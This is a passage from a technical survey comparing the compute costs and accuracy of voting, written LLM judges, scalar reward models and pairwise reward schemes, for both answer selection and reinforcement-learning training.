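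The formula leaves out the arithmetic for reading, which is roughly one unit per solution if the server reuses that work across judgements. This omission matters with one judgement per solution but hardly at all with 32.

### How much compute a written judge needs

Earlier papers compared judging with self-consistency at equal numbers of solutions, which makes judging look efficient. With 32 judgements of each solution, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched self-consistency using a quarter as many solutions. But each judged solution takes 65 times as much compute as an unjudged one, so the total compute was about 16 times higher. Across all the settings that Singhi and colleagues tried with this model, judging needed at least 8 times the compute to match self-consistency, and 128 times to gain 3.8%.

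| Model | Problems | Compute to match self-consistency's best | Reported gain | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained judge | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained judge | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained judge | AIME 2024 | 16× | almost double | 256× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted judge | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted judge | GPQA | not given | 2.5% | 256× |
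| QwQ 32B, prompted judge | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The often-quoted factor of 8 comes from the first row, and the other models range from 4 to 64. The gains are also less certain than the compute figures, because the evaluation used only 128 MATH problems and 64 GPQA questions. A gain of 2.5% on GPQA is fewer than two questions.

The gains were largest on hard problems, where the most common answer is more often wrong. On the most difficult level of MATH, the trained Llama judge improved on self-consistency by up to 30% in relative terms. The near-doubling on AIME 2024 fits this pattern, since AIME is much harder than MATH, the only dataset the judge was trained on.

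The break-even point also depends on the judge. The 8-billion-parameter model needed up to 16 times less compute to reach a given accuracy when it was trained to judge than when it was only prompted to. Singhi and colleagues expect better judges to need fewer judgements per solution, so their multiples apply mainly to the judges of early 2025.

### Splitting the budget between solutions and judgements

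A developer who does use a written judge still has to choose S and V. Singhi and colleagues found the best split at each budget for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and fitted two curves, where C is the total compute:

S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39

With ten times the compute, the developer should generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and judge each one about 2.5 times as often. From results for three models, the researchers conclude that solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as judgements. This is a ratio of exponents, so if the number of judgements per solution rises by 10%, the number of solutions should rise by about 15 to 20%.

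These exponents don't transfer reliably to other judges and subjects. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) tested an adaptation of them on solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each judge call went to one of eight language models, chosen at random, and counted as much toward the budget as a solution. The table shows how many percentage points worse each rule did than the best split in hindsight, averaged over budgets.

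| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One judgement per solution | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judgements per solution | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| The exponents of Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Split chosen from a labelled pilot | 0.06 | 0.02 |

With the number of solutions held fixed, taking the majority of nine judgements instead of using a single judgement barely changed the results on MATH-500. On GPQA, it added 1.2 points with 4 solutions and 4.8 points with 64.

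The difference comes from the judges' errors. Suppose the system picks at random among the solutions that the judge accepts. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, and the judge accepts right solutions with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, then no number of solutions can raise the success rate above

ceiling = t × p ÷ (t × p + f × (1 − p))

On MATH-500, one judge call accepted 93.1% of the right solutions and 50.7% of the wrong ones. For a problem that the policy solves 30% of the time, sampling more solutions and picking an accepted one can raise accuracy to at most 44.0%, and four solutions already reach 43.3%. Nine calls accepted 95.5% of the right solutions and 53.4% of the wrong ones, which lowers this ceiling to 43.4%. A third of the wrong solutions were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong solutions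 than one call did, and the average ceiling rose from 56.9% to 63.8%.

For each problem in a calibration set, Iyengar's pilot used 32 solutions, their correctness labels and the judges' verdicts. A script can supply the labels for problems with answer keys. The pilot can also show whether a different selector would do better. Choosing the solution with the highest combined score from several judges and reward models reached 86 to 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the yes-or-no judges. On GPQA, the same method reached only 43%, below the 46 to 49% from a single judge call.

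### Adding a small scalar model to the vote

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, made judging so cheap that it barely competes with solving. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, and a scalar model with 1.5 billion parameters scored them. For 32 solutions to a problem from AIME 2025, the average compute was:

- 2.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs to write the solutions
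- 4.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs to score them with the scalar model, or 2% of the cost of writing
- 3.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs to judge each of them once with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter generative judge

Two per cent of the budget would generate less than one additional solution, so the scalar model needs to improve the choice only slightly to be worthwhile. Used by itself, however, it made the choice worse, because it overrates some wrong solutions. Best-of-N with its scores was right 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for self-consistency.

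The remedy is to combine the scores with the vote. Weighted self-consistency adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. Pessimistic verification averages the scores instead and subtracts a penalty that is larger for rarer answers:

value of a final answer = mean score − α × ln N ÷ (n + 1)

Here N is the number of solutions, n is how many of them reach this answer, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0, only the mean score matters, and with a very large α the method becomes self-consistency. The researchers used 0.5. In this made-up example with eight solutions, 15 is the right answer:

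| Final answer | Scores of the solutions | Votes | Sum | Mean | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 15 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 3 | 2.40 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.43 |

Self-consistency picks 12, best-of-N picks 40, and both combined methods pick 15. The scores should lie on a fixed scale such as 0 to 1, because raw scores from a scalar model can be negative, and each additional solution with a negative score would lower its answer's total.

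| Method, 32 solutions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 56.9 |
| Self-consistency | 83.4 | 66.6 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 63.9 |
| Weighted self-consistency | 85.6 | 68.8 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 65.6 |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 2.5-point gain over self-consistency amounts to less than one problem. The researchers report error margins of about half a point, but these come from redrawing solutions to the same problems and give little indication of how the methods would do on new ones. The better evidence is that both combined methods also led on AIME 2024, GPQA and a fourth test set. The GPQA result is the most encouraging, since the scalar model was trained only on mathematics.

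The scalar model read only the final write-up of each solution. Including the policy's long reasoning before the write-up took more compute and made the scores less accurate.

### Model size and writing in the 76-fold gap

One pass of Heimdall took 76 times as many FLOPs as the scalar model, mostly because Heimdall has about 21 times as many parameters. The written critiques account for the remaining factor of about 3.6 (76 / 21).

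| Reward model for 32 solutions | FLOPs | Relative to writing the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B scalar model | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2% |
| 1.5B judge writing as much as Heimdall (estimate) | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 7% |
| 32B scalar model (estimate) | 8.7 × 10¹⁵ | 44% |
| Heimdall, one pass | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | 155% |

Writing out a judgment matters much more when compute is measured in chip time. On one H100, the scalar model scored 32 solutions in 1.66 seconds, while two passes of Heimdall took 3,424 seconds. One pass took about 1,000 times as long as the scalar model. If time also scales with model size, writing accounts for a factor of about 50 of that difference.

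At equal compute, pessimistic verification with Heimdall did best with two judgements per solution, and it outperformed the scalar methods above 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per problem. That much compute is enough for about 34 solutions with scalar scores, or eight or nine with two written judgements each. Written judging became competitive at far less compute here than in most of the experiments by Singhi and colleagues, probably because Heimdall is a stronger judge and the method also counts how often each answer occurs.

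Montgomery and colleagues' largest reported advantage for the scalar methods, 15.3%, needs careful interpretation because it applies to a limit of 13.8 minutes per problem on one chip. By their timings, that limit gives the generative method about two solutions to choose from and the scalar model about 16.

### Equal token budgets in 2026

More elaborate judging has not clearly beaten voting with equal compute. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a system that rewrites a solution as separate steps, has judges check each step, and declines to answer if the solution fails. On GPQA, it generated about 45,000 tokens per question, equivalent to 8.5 ordinary solutions. It answered 35% of the questions and got 87.6% of those right.

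For comparison, the researchers sampled eight solutions per question and kept the 35 questions out of 100 on which the solutions agreed most. Voting was right on 82.9% of these. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from 8.2 points in favour of voting to 18.5 in favour of step-checking, so the experiment doesn't show which method is more accurate. With 30 solutions per question, voting used 1.57 times as many tokens as step-checking and was right on 92.7% of 41 questions.

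*BOSS* (2026) limits an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 4,000 tokens per problem, including those used for judging. On the same set of solutions, replacing a plain vote with repeated pairwise judging raised average accuracy from 58.4% to 60.3%. When compared with other methods at roughly equal token use, the full method led only in the comparison with the larger budget. It beat one method by 1.4 points at around 3,850 tokens but trailed another, Adaptive-Consistency, by 0.2 points at around 2,500.

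### A judge stronger than the policy

The results change when a much stronger model does the judging. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), models with 4 to 12 billion parameters wrote four solutions per problem. When the final answers differed, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b read one solution for each distinct answer and picked the one it judged best.

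| Test | Vote of four | Stronger judge | At least one of four right | Additional tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 88.5 | 94.1 | 94.5 | 21% |
| MATH-500 | 56.4 | 66.0 | 68.8 | 49% |
| JEEBench (Indian engineering entrance exam) | 24.0 | 36.7 | 41.8 | 69% |

The judge uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, so generating a token takes about as much arithmetic as it does with the small models. The researchers didn't run the matching vote among eight solutions. Since the fourth solution had added only 0.6 to 1.4 points, four more would probably not have closed the gap.

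Agrawal and colleagues also had the small models check their own solutions, using a structured checklist. Accuracy fell by 2.2 to 3.3 points below the plain vote, while gpt-oss-120b gained 3.5 to 5.9 points with the same checklist. A simple calculation explains why. A judge should overrule the majority only if

P(judge accepts | right) ÷ P(judge accepts | wrong) > odds that the majority answer is right ÷ odds that the minority answer is right

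On GSM8K, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time. The odds of being right are about 3.5 and 0.11, so a judge needs a ratio above 32 to overrule a three-to-one majority. The small models reached 1.6 when judging their own answers, and gpt-oss-120b reached 47.5. A developer can estimate these numbers from a few hundred problems with known answers.

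A judge that strong might do better by answering the question itself. Agrawal and colleagues didn't test this, but *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) did for questions about videos. On one benchmark, a judge was more accurate when it answered alone than when it picked among a 27-billion-parameter model's answers, and it also saved the compute needed to read them. Selecting worked better for a stronger judge on the same benchmark and for the first judge on a different benchmark. The study recommends skipping the judge if the vote already does nearly as well as the best possible choice among the answers.

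### One judgement for all the solutions

In generative selection, the judge reads all the solutions in one prompt and writes the number of the best one. *GenSelect* (2025), which introduced the method, uses knockout rounds when the solutions don't fit in one prompt. For a single round, the formula becomes

cost = S + λ

With eight solutions and λ = 2, selection takes 10 units of compute, compared with 24 for judging each solution once. The judge has to read every solution either way.

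Small models are bad at this without training. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for picking a correct solution from a set in which at most half were correct. The table shows its accuracy when the original model wrote eight solutions to each problem. HMMT is another mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

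| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 37.9 | 25.0 | 33.5 |
| Vote of eight | 52.6 | 25.0 | not possible |
| 1.7B selector, prompted | 38.3 | 26.7 | 34.7 |
| 1.7B selector, trained on maths | 54.2 | 36.3 | 36.5 |
| 8B selector, prompted | 55.4 | 38.8 | 41.2 |
| At least one of eight right | 60.0 | 53.3 | 45.6 |

The selector beats voting by only half a problem on AIME, but its 11-point lead on HMMT is substantial. Voting gained nothing on HMMT, even though more than half of the problems had at least one correct solution. Toshniwal and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of solutions, which slightly favours the selector because selection takes extra compute. The compute for one selection would have generated only a few more solutions to vote on, which probably would not have changed the HMMT result much.

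The trained selector also worked on solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model, where it beat voting by 6 points on HMMT. Each selector token takes about a fifth as much compute as a token from that model, so selection adds little compute. On code, the selector added less than a point for that model, and the researchers suggest that imperfect unit tests made the selector's training signal noisier.

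### Programs, essays and advice

Self-consistency needs a way to tell when two answers are the same. This is difficult for programs and essays, because two correct programs can have almost no lines in common and two good essays can reach different conclusions. The finding that voting uses compute more efficiently than judging therefore doesn't apply to these tasks, where the alternative to judging is often to show the user the first answer.

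Judging helps with programs, particularly when the judge compares them in pairs. In *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote programs and judged them, using 64 calls in total. Scoring each program separately picked a correct one about 33% of the time, and comparing them in pairs did so about 45% of the time. Separate scores often failed to distinguish the candidates. In one case the model gave 12 of 16 programs full marks and chose one that was too slow. The pairwise method first compares every program with a few others, then uses its remaining calls to compare programs with similar records, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament.

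The same approach also worked for fixing bugs in real software. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 reported bugs and judged them without running any code. The first patch fixed the bug 26.3% of the time. Choosing the patch that scored highest when each was scored separately raised this to 28.3%, and choosing the winner of pairwise comparisons raised it to 33.3%. Pairwise comparison therefore gained 7 points over the first patch but used more than eight times the compute, so it suits bugs that would do serious harm if left unfixed.

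A developer can extend voting to ordinary prose by grouping answers with similar meanings and returning the most typical answer from the largest group. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) tried this in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, with models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and up to 64 answers per prompt. On 200 mathematics problems, voting raised one model's accuracy from 59% to 67.5%. On open-ended prompts, the largest gain for any model was 0.30 points on a ten-point scale.

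The answers were too alike for the vote to matter. All 64 answers to "Should I buy a horse?" opened the same way and differed only in the considerations they listed. For a typical open-ended prompt, 97% of the answers fell into one group, compared with 38% for the same model before instruction training. Raising the temperature to 1.5 made the answers more varied but worse, and voting over them scored 0.64 points below a single answer at the normal temperature. *ModeX* (2026) instead selects answers by shared wording. Ahmed and Elafifi note that it reports gains for larger models on summaries, code and mathematics.

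A reward model may detect differences in quality between answers with the same gist, but a vote can't. *StoryAlign* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter reward model for fiction that picked the best of 16 stories by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its choice lost fewer than 30% of head-to-head comparisons with the choices of other reward models. Scoring each story in one pass would add about 11% to the FLOPs used to write them.

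But the reward model has to suit the task. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) studies writing in a particular user's style and scores each chosen text by its overlap with a reference text. When choosing among 64 candidates, a ranking model built for this task beat four general reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2, on all nine datasets.

For essays and advice, writing the candidates usually takes more compute than scoring them. Sixteen stories from a 70-billion-parameter model take about as many FLOPs as one story of the same length from a model with 1.1 trillion active parameters. Before paying for sixteen drafts and a scorer, a developer can have readers compare the selected drafts with single answers from the best model available for the same price.

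## Producing rewards inside a reinforcement learning run

A judge that writes out its reasoning makes a training run longer and more expensive. The developer can reduce both the time and the expense by having the judge make fewer comparisons per prompt and by scheduling the work so that chips rarely sit idle. Nvidia trained one model with 16 comparisons per prompt and a later one with 120.

### Counting the judge's calls

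For a prompt with n rollouts, the developer can choose among several patterns:

- **Pointwise:** the judge scores each rollout by itself, which takes n calls.
- **Ring:** the judge compares the first rollout with the second, the second with the third, and so on, and finally the last with the first. This also takes n calls.
- **Reference answers:** the judge compares every rollout with each of k fixed answers (anchors), which takes n × k calls.
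- **All pairs:** the judge compares every rollout with every other, which takes n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 calls.

The table applies these counts to 128 prompts with 16 rollouts each. In the last column, the 8-billion-parameter judge from the worked step writes 1,000 tokens per call on one H100.

| Pattern | Calls per prompt | Calls per step | Chip time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 16 | 2,048 | 310 s |
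| Ring | 16 | 2,048 | 480 s |
| One reference answer, both orders | 32 | 4,096 | 960 s |
| All pairs, one order | 120 | 15,360 | 3,600 s |
| Eight reference answers, one order | 128 | 16,384 | 3,800 s |
| All pairs, both orders | 240 | 30,720 | 7,200 s |

A ring of pairwise comparisons takes longer than pointwise scoring because each call reads two answers and needs a larger cache. Eight H100s would finish the ring in a minute and comparisons of all pairs in seven and a half minutes. Researchers at Meta and Yale measured a sixfold slowdown from pairwise judging in their own training.

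### What the cheaper patterns lose

Comparing answers in a ring makes each answer's reward depend on which opponents it happens to get. Suppose a judge never errs, and an answer's reward is the number of comparisons it wins. If the judge compares all pairs, the eighth-best of 16 answers always gets 8 wins. In a randomly ordered ring, the judge compares it with only two others. Both are worse 27% of the time, which gives it the same reward as the best answer, and both are better 20% of the time, which gives it the same reward as the worst. Having the judge also rate each answer on a scale reduces this problem, because a good answer can lose to a better one and still get a high rating.

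With pointwise scoring, an answer's reward doesn't depend on which other answer it happens to be compared with, but the judge may apply different standards to different answers and often gives several the same score. Comparing all pairs gives the most information, but the verdicts can contradict each other, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues tested several patterns for judging rollouts with the same judge. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,000 chat prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt and an untrained copy of that model as the judge. In the pivot pattern, the judge compares one randomly chosen rollout with each of the others, in both orders. In the triplet pattern, it scores three rollouts at a time.

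| Pattern | Calls per prompt | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard 2.0, hard prompts | Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Pointwise | 8 | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Pivot | 14 | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Triplets | 56 | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

On hard prompts, the policy improved only with the two patterns that use the most compute. Those gains, 2.1 and 3.7 points, are probably real, since the margin of error is about one point either way. In creative writing, every pattern roughly doubled the win rate, and the differences between patterns are within the margin of error. The judge was small and untrained, and a better one might produce useful scores with fewer calls.

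### Nemotron 3 Nano's ring

Nvidia trained a large judge to supply rewards for a small policy. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the policy has 31.6 billion parameters and uses 3.2 billion of them per token. The judge started from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning model with 235 billion parameters that uses 22 billion per token. Each token the judge writes therefore takes about seven times as much arithmetic as a token from the policy.

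The judge reads a conversation and two candidate answers and reasons about their strengths and weaknesses. It then rates each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Nvidia trained it with GRPO on human preference data and synthetic safety examples, showing it each pair in both orders. The reward was

reward = −10 × (1 if the format is wrong) − error in first rating − error in second rating − error in ranking

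If people rated two answers 4 and 2 and gave the pair a ranking score of 2, a judge that outputs 5, 2 and 1 gets a reward of −2, because its first rating and its ranking score are each off by one. This reward also teaches the judge how large the difference between the answers is, whereas DeepSeek-GRM's training rewarded only the right order. The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench rose steadily during training.

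To train the policy, Nvidia used 128 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. The report calls running all 120 comparisons per prompt "prohibitively expensive", so Nvidia arranged the answers in a ring and compared each one only with its two neighbors. Each answer appears first in one comparison and second in the other, which evens out some of the judge's position bias without extra calls. The answer's base reward is the average of its two ratings.

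When the judge gives both answers the same rating, the ranking breaks the tie:

first answer's score = rating + (3.5 − ranking)

second answer's score = rating + (ranking − 3.5)

Two answers rated 4 with a ranking of 3 end up with 4.5 and 3.5. With a ranking of 1, they would get 6.5 and 1.5, a wider gap than any pair with different ratings can have. A developer who copies this method may want to cap the correction.

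Nvidia doesn't compare the ring with other patterns or with a scalar reward model. The finished policy scored 67.7 on Arena-Hard 2.0, against 57.8 for a Qwen3 model of similar size, but that result reflects the whole training process.

### Controlling the length of reasoning

The policy's outputs quickly grew longer during this training, mostly in the reasoning before the final answer. The judge received only the final answer, so the length of the reasoning couldn't directly affect its scores. The extra reasoning apparently made the answers slightly better, but Nvidia considered most of it unnecessary for chat.

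The remedy compares lengths within each group of rollouts:

w = 1 − (length − shortest length) ÷ (longest length − shortest length)

adjustment = 0.5 × (w − group's mean w)

If four rollouts have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens of reasoning, their values of w are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, and their rewards change by +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28. Nvidia applies the same formula separately to the length of the final answer. The rollout with the shortest reasoning and the one with the shortest final answer each get another 0.5 points if their base reward reaches the group's 80th percentile. This condition stops the policy from earning the bonuses with short, poor answers.

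Verbosity fell by 30% during training, with no loss of accuracy. Shorter outputs take less compute to generate in every later training step and after release. However, the formula always puts half a point between the shortest and longest reasoning, even if they differ by only ten tokens. When the judge's ratings are close, a trivial difference in length could decide which answer the policy learns from.

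### Nemotron-Cascade 2 and all pairs

Three months later, in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia switched to having the judge compare all 120 pairs of responses per prompt to ensure high-quality training signals. The policy started from the same base model as Nemotron 3 Nano, and the judge recipe and length adjustments were also the same.

Each reward now averages ratings from 15 comparisons instead of 2. If the errors in those ratings were independent, the typical error in the reward would shrink by a factor of about 2.7. The real improvement is probably smaller, because a judge that overrates a certain kind of answer will overrate it in every comparison.

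This was practical because the run lasted only about 30 steps. It used roughly 460,000 comparisons, as many as a ring would need for 225 steps. The new model scored 83.5 on Arena-Hard 2.0, almost 16 points above Nemotron 3 Nano. However, the new model also had different fine-tuning data and several additional training stages, and Yang and colleagues didn't test a ring.

They also found a way to reuse what a policy has learned from the judge. In on-policy distillation, the policy writes an answer, and a teacher model computes how probable it finds each token:

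advantage of a token = log P(token, teacher) − log P(token, policy)

A token with probability 0.2 under the policy and 0.4 under the teacher gets an advantage of +0.69, so the update makes it more likely. The teacher only has to read the answer, and the policy gets separate feedback on every token. One of the three teachers was a copy of the model that had already trained with the judge's rewards.

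| Method | Steps | Arena-Hard 2.0, hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| Training with the judge | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| Training with the judge | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation matched or beat training with the judge with a third as many steps, and by default used only 512 answers per step. But the teacher has to be trained first, which takes the judge's full compute. The method saves the most compute when later training stages damage a skill that an earlier checkpoint still has, which is why Nvidia used it.

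### Comparing with a fixed answer

*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, uses a single reference answer per prompt. Its reward model works much like GRAM. It compares each rollout with the reference in both orders, without written reasoning, and the reward is the probability that the rollout is better, averaged over the two orders. A rollout identical to the reference gets exactly 0.5.

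With a 70-billion-parameter policy, this scored 52.3 overall on ByteDance's internal tests, compared with 50.9 for standard PPO. Among public tests, it gained 4.0 points on KOR-Bench, a reasoning test, and 3.0 on GPQA, but lost 1.5 on LiveCodeBench.

The choice of reference answer affected the final score. The team sampled several answers from the model before training and used a pointwise reward model to pick one. In experiments on a smaller policy, the final score was 39.2 with a single random answer as the reference, 40.7 with the best of 5, 41.7 with the best of 30 and 41.2 with the best of 50. With too many candidates, the reward model probably started to pick answers that it scored too highly. Even the worst of 5 gave 40.1, better than the random answer. Xu and colleagues attribute this to consistency, since a random answer can be excellent for one prompt and poor for the next, which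 makes it harder to beat on some prompts than on others.

A fixed reference becomes less informative as the policy improves, because the rewards are all close to 1 once every rollout clearly beats it. The ByteDance team considers this an advantage, since the policy then stops optimising prompts it already handles well. They used PPO, whereas GRPO would enlarge the small differences between these rewards.

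### RRC's anchors

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, investigated why judges that rank answers well often make little difference in training. They attribute this to using a verdict's probability as the reward, because written reasoning pushes that probability toward 0 or 1. When they trained a pointwise judge, 88% of its probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, so most good answers received almost the same reward.

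The method counts wins instead of using the probabilities. One version compares the rollouts with each other, and the other compares each rollout with a set of anchor answers, which a fixed model writes before training. With eight anchors, a rollout's reward can take nine values, from zero wins to eight. The judge can also vote several times on each comparison.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with eight rollouts per prompt. The scalar model and the judge were the same size and learned from the same preference pairs, though the judge also learned from the annotators' written explanations.

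| Source of rewards | Calls per prompt | Training time | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 8 | 8.2 h | 33.2 |
| Judge, verdict probability | 8 | 10.5 h | 35.8 |
| Judge, all pairs | 28 | 13.2 h | 38.7 |
| Judge, eight anchors | 64 | 10.6 h | 39.4 |
| Judge, all pairs, 8 votes | 224 | 15.2 h | 40.0 |
| Judge, eight anchors, 8 votes | 512 | 11.8 h | 41.3 |

Counting wins against anchors gained 3.6 points over using probabilities, and voting added another 1.9. The extra calls alone don't explain the first gain. In a separate test with a 3-billion-parameter judge, the probability method reached 32.8 at best with as many calls as the ranking methods, while counting wins reached 35.8 with anchors and 36.4 with all pairs.

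Using anchors takes fewer judge calls than comparing all pairs of rollouts only if there are fewer than half as many anchors as other rollouts to compare each one with. With eight rollouts, that means three anchors or fewer. Wang and colleagues present anchors as a way to save calls, but their eight anchors needed more than twice as many calls as all pairs. Training still took less time, possibly because the judge can compare a rollout with the anchors as soon as the policy finishes writing it, while a comparison between two rollouts has to wait for both.

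More votes and more anchors both improved the policy, with diminishing returns. Eight or sixteen anchors gave most of the benefit, and with 256 the results levelled off or fell slightly. When rollouts compete with each other, the verdicts can contradict one another, so the researchers settle the comparisons with the clearest votes first and discard any later verdict that would create a cycle. This added 0.6 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 with the 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 with the larger one.

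The number of wins still needs to be scaled appropriately if the run combines it with other rewards. Wang and colleagues multiply it by 0.1 and, when the policy reasons before answering, add a reward of 1 for correct formatting. Multipliers from 0.05 to 0.5 worked about equally well, but those above 1 made the policy worse.

### CE-RM's shared criteria

*CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about pairwise judges. The researchers, from Peking University, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, wanted to explain why high benchmark scores often don't carry over to training. They point out that most judges learn from pairs and most benchmarks test pairs, while GRPO needs a score for each response in a group. They therefore built a pointwise judge with only 4 billion parameters.

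CE-RM writes criteria after reading only the prompt, then scores each answer against them from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. Most judges write criteria after seeing an answer, so they may apply different standards to two answers to the same prompt. In a preliminary test with Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's large general-purpose model, using the same criteria for every answer to a prompt raised accuracy by 0.3 points on RewardBench, 1.0 on RewardBench 2 and 1.5 on RM-Bench. These benchmarks have two, four and six answers per prompt, respectively, so the benefit may grow with the number of answers, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

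The judge was a small Qwen3 model, first trained to imitate about 2,200 examples from Qwen3-Max and then trained with reinforcement learning on about 5,700 preference pairs. For each pair, it wrote four sets of criteria and assessed each answer twice under each set. Suppose under one set the preferred answer scores 8 and 6.5 and the other answer scores 7 and 5. The preferred answer wins three of the four comparisons, so the criteria get a reward of 0.75. The assessment that gave 8 gets a reward of 1, because 8 beats both 7 and 5, while the one that gave 6.5 gets 0.5, because 6.5 beats only 5. Preference pairs can therefore train a pointwise judge without anyone supplying scores.

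Hu and colleagues used the judge to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy for 250 steps. The baselines included CompassJudger, an older pointwise judge with 32 billion parameters, and a version of their own judge that wrote separate criteria for each answer.

| Source of rewards | Rollouts per prompt | Arena-Hard 2.0, hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 9.8 | 14.4 |
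| CompassJudger, 32B | 8 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
| Separate criteria, 4B | 8 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| CE-RM, 4B | 4 | 16.3 | 42.9 |
| CE-RM, 4B, average of 4 judgements | 4 | 17.6 | 48.0 |
| CE-RM, 4B | 8 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

Shared criteria and additional judgements both made a large difference. With four rollouts, averaging four judgements of each worked almost as well as judging eight rollouts once each. If an answer and a critique each take 1,000 tokens, the extra judgements use less than a quarter of the FLOPs needed to generate, judge and train on four more rollouts. Averaging is therefore worth trying before adding rollouts when the judge is small and the policy is larger.

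These experiments don't settle whether pointwise or pairwise judging is better. Hu and colleagues tested no pairwise judge in training, and Wang and colleagues tested no pointwise judge that writes out a score under shared criteria. Both got better results when rewards for the same prompt came from a common standard, either a list of criteria or a set of anchors. Pointwise scoring with shared criteria takes less compute, needing only 17 calls for 16 rollouts, so it makes sense to try it first.

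### Training the judge on the policy's own answers

For mathematics, Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge to score answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b first marked about 18,800 of the policy's answers to difficult problems as correct or incorrect, and the judge was trained on these. The judge then gave the policy pointwise rewards without seeing reference answers. The table shows the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions.

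| Source of rewards | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 35.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B scalar model | 36.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as judge | 38.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b as judge | 41.3 |
| Qwen3 32B as judge, no extra training | 41.9 |
| The same judge, trained on Qwen3 8B's answers | 40.4 |
| The same judge, trained on the policy's answers | 43.4 |

Writing out reasoning didn't by itself make a judge better. The Llama judge did no better than Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model built on the same Llama model, while a much smaller Qwen3 judge beat both. This fits the earlier evidence that a model needs to be good at mathematics to judge it.

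Training on another model's answers may have made the 32-billion-parameter judge less useful, even though its accuracy on such answers improved. Training on the policy's own answers raised the judge's accuracy on them from 70% to 81%, but the policy gained only 1.5 points, which could be chance on competitions with so few problems. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that a policy learns little from even an accurate judge when its rollouts are all correct or all incorrect. The training didn't improve the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which stayed at 57%.

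A strong judge was also useful where reference answers existed. When the right answer was a complicated expression, a judge trained to use the reference gave an average of 43.2, compared with 35.7 for a rule-based checker. On problems with simple answers, the judge's advantage was small enough (40.9 against 39.6) that the checker is the better choice.

The resources were large for such a small policy. Meta used 128 H200 chips to train the judge and 64 to train the policy.

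### Keeping the judge busy

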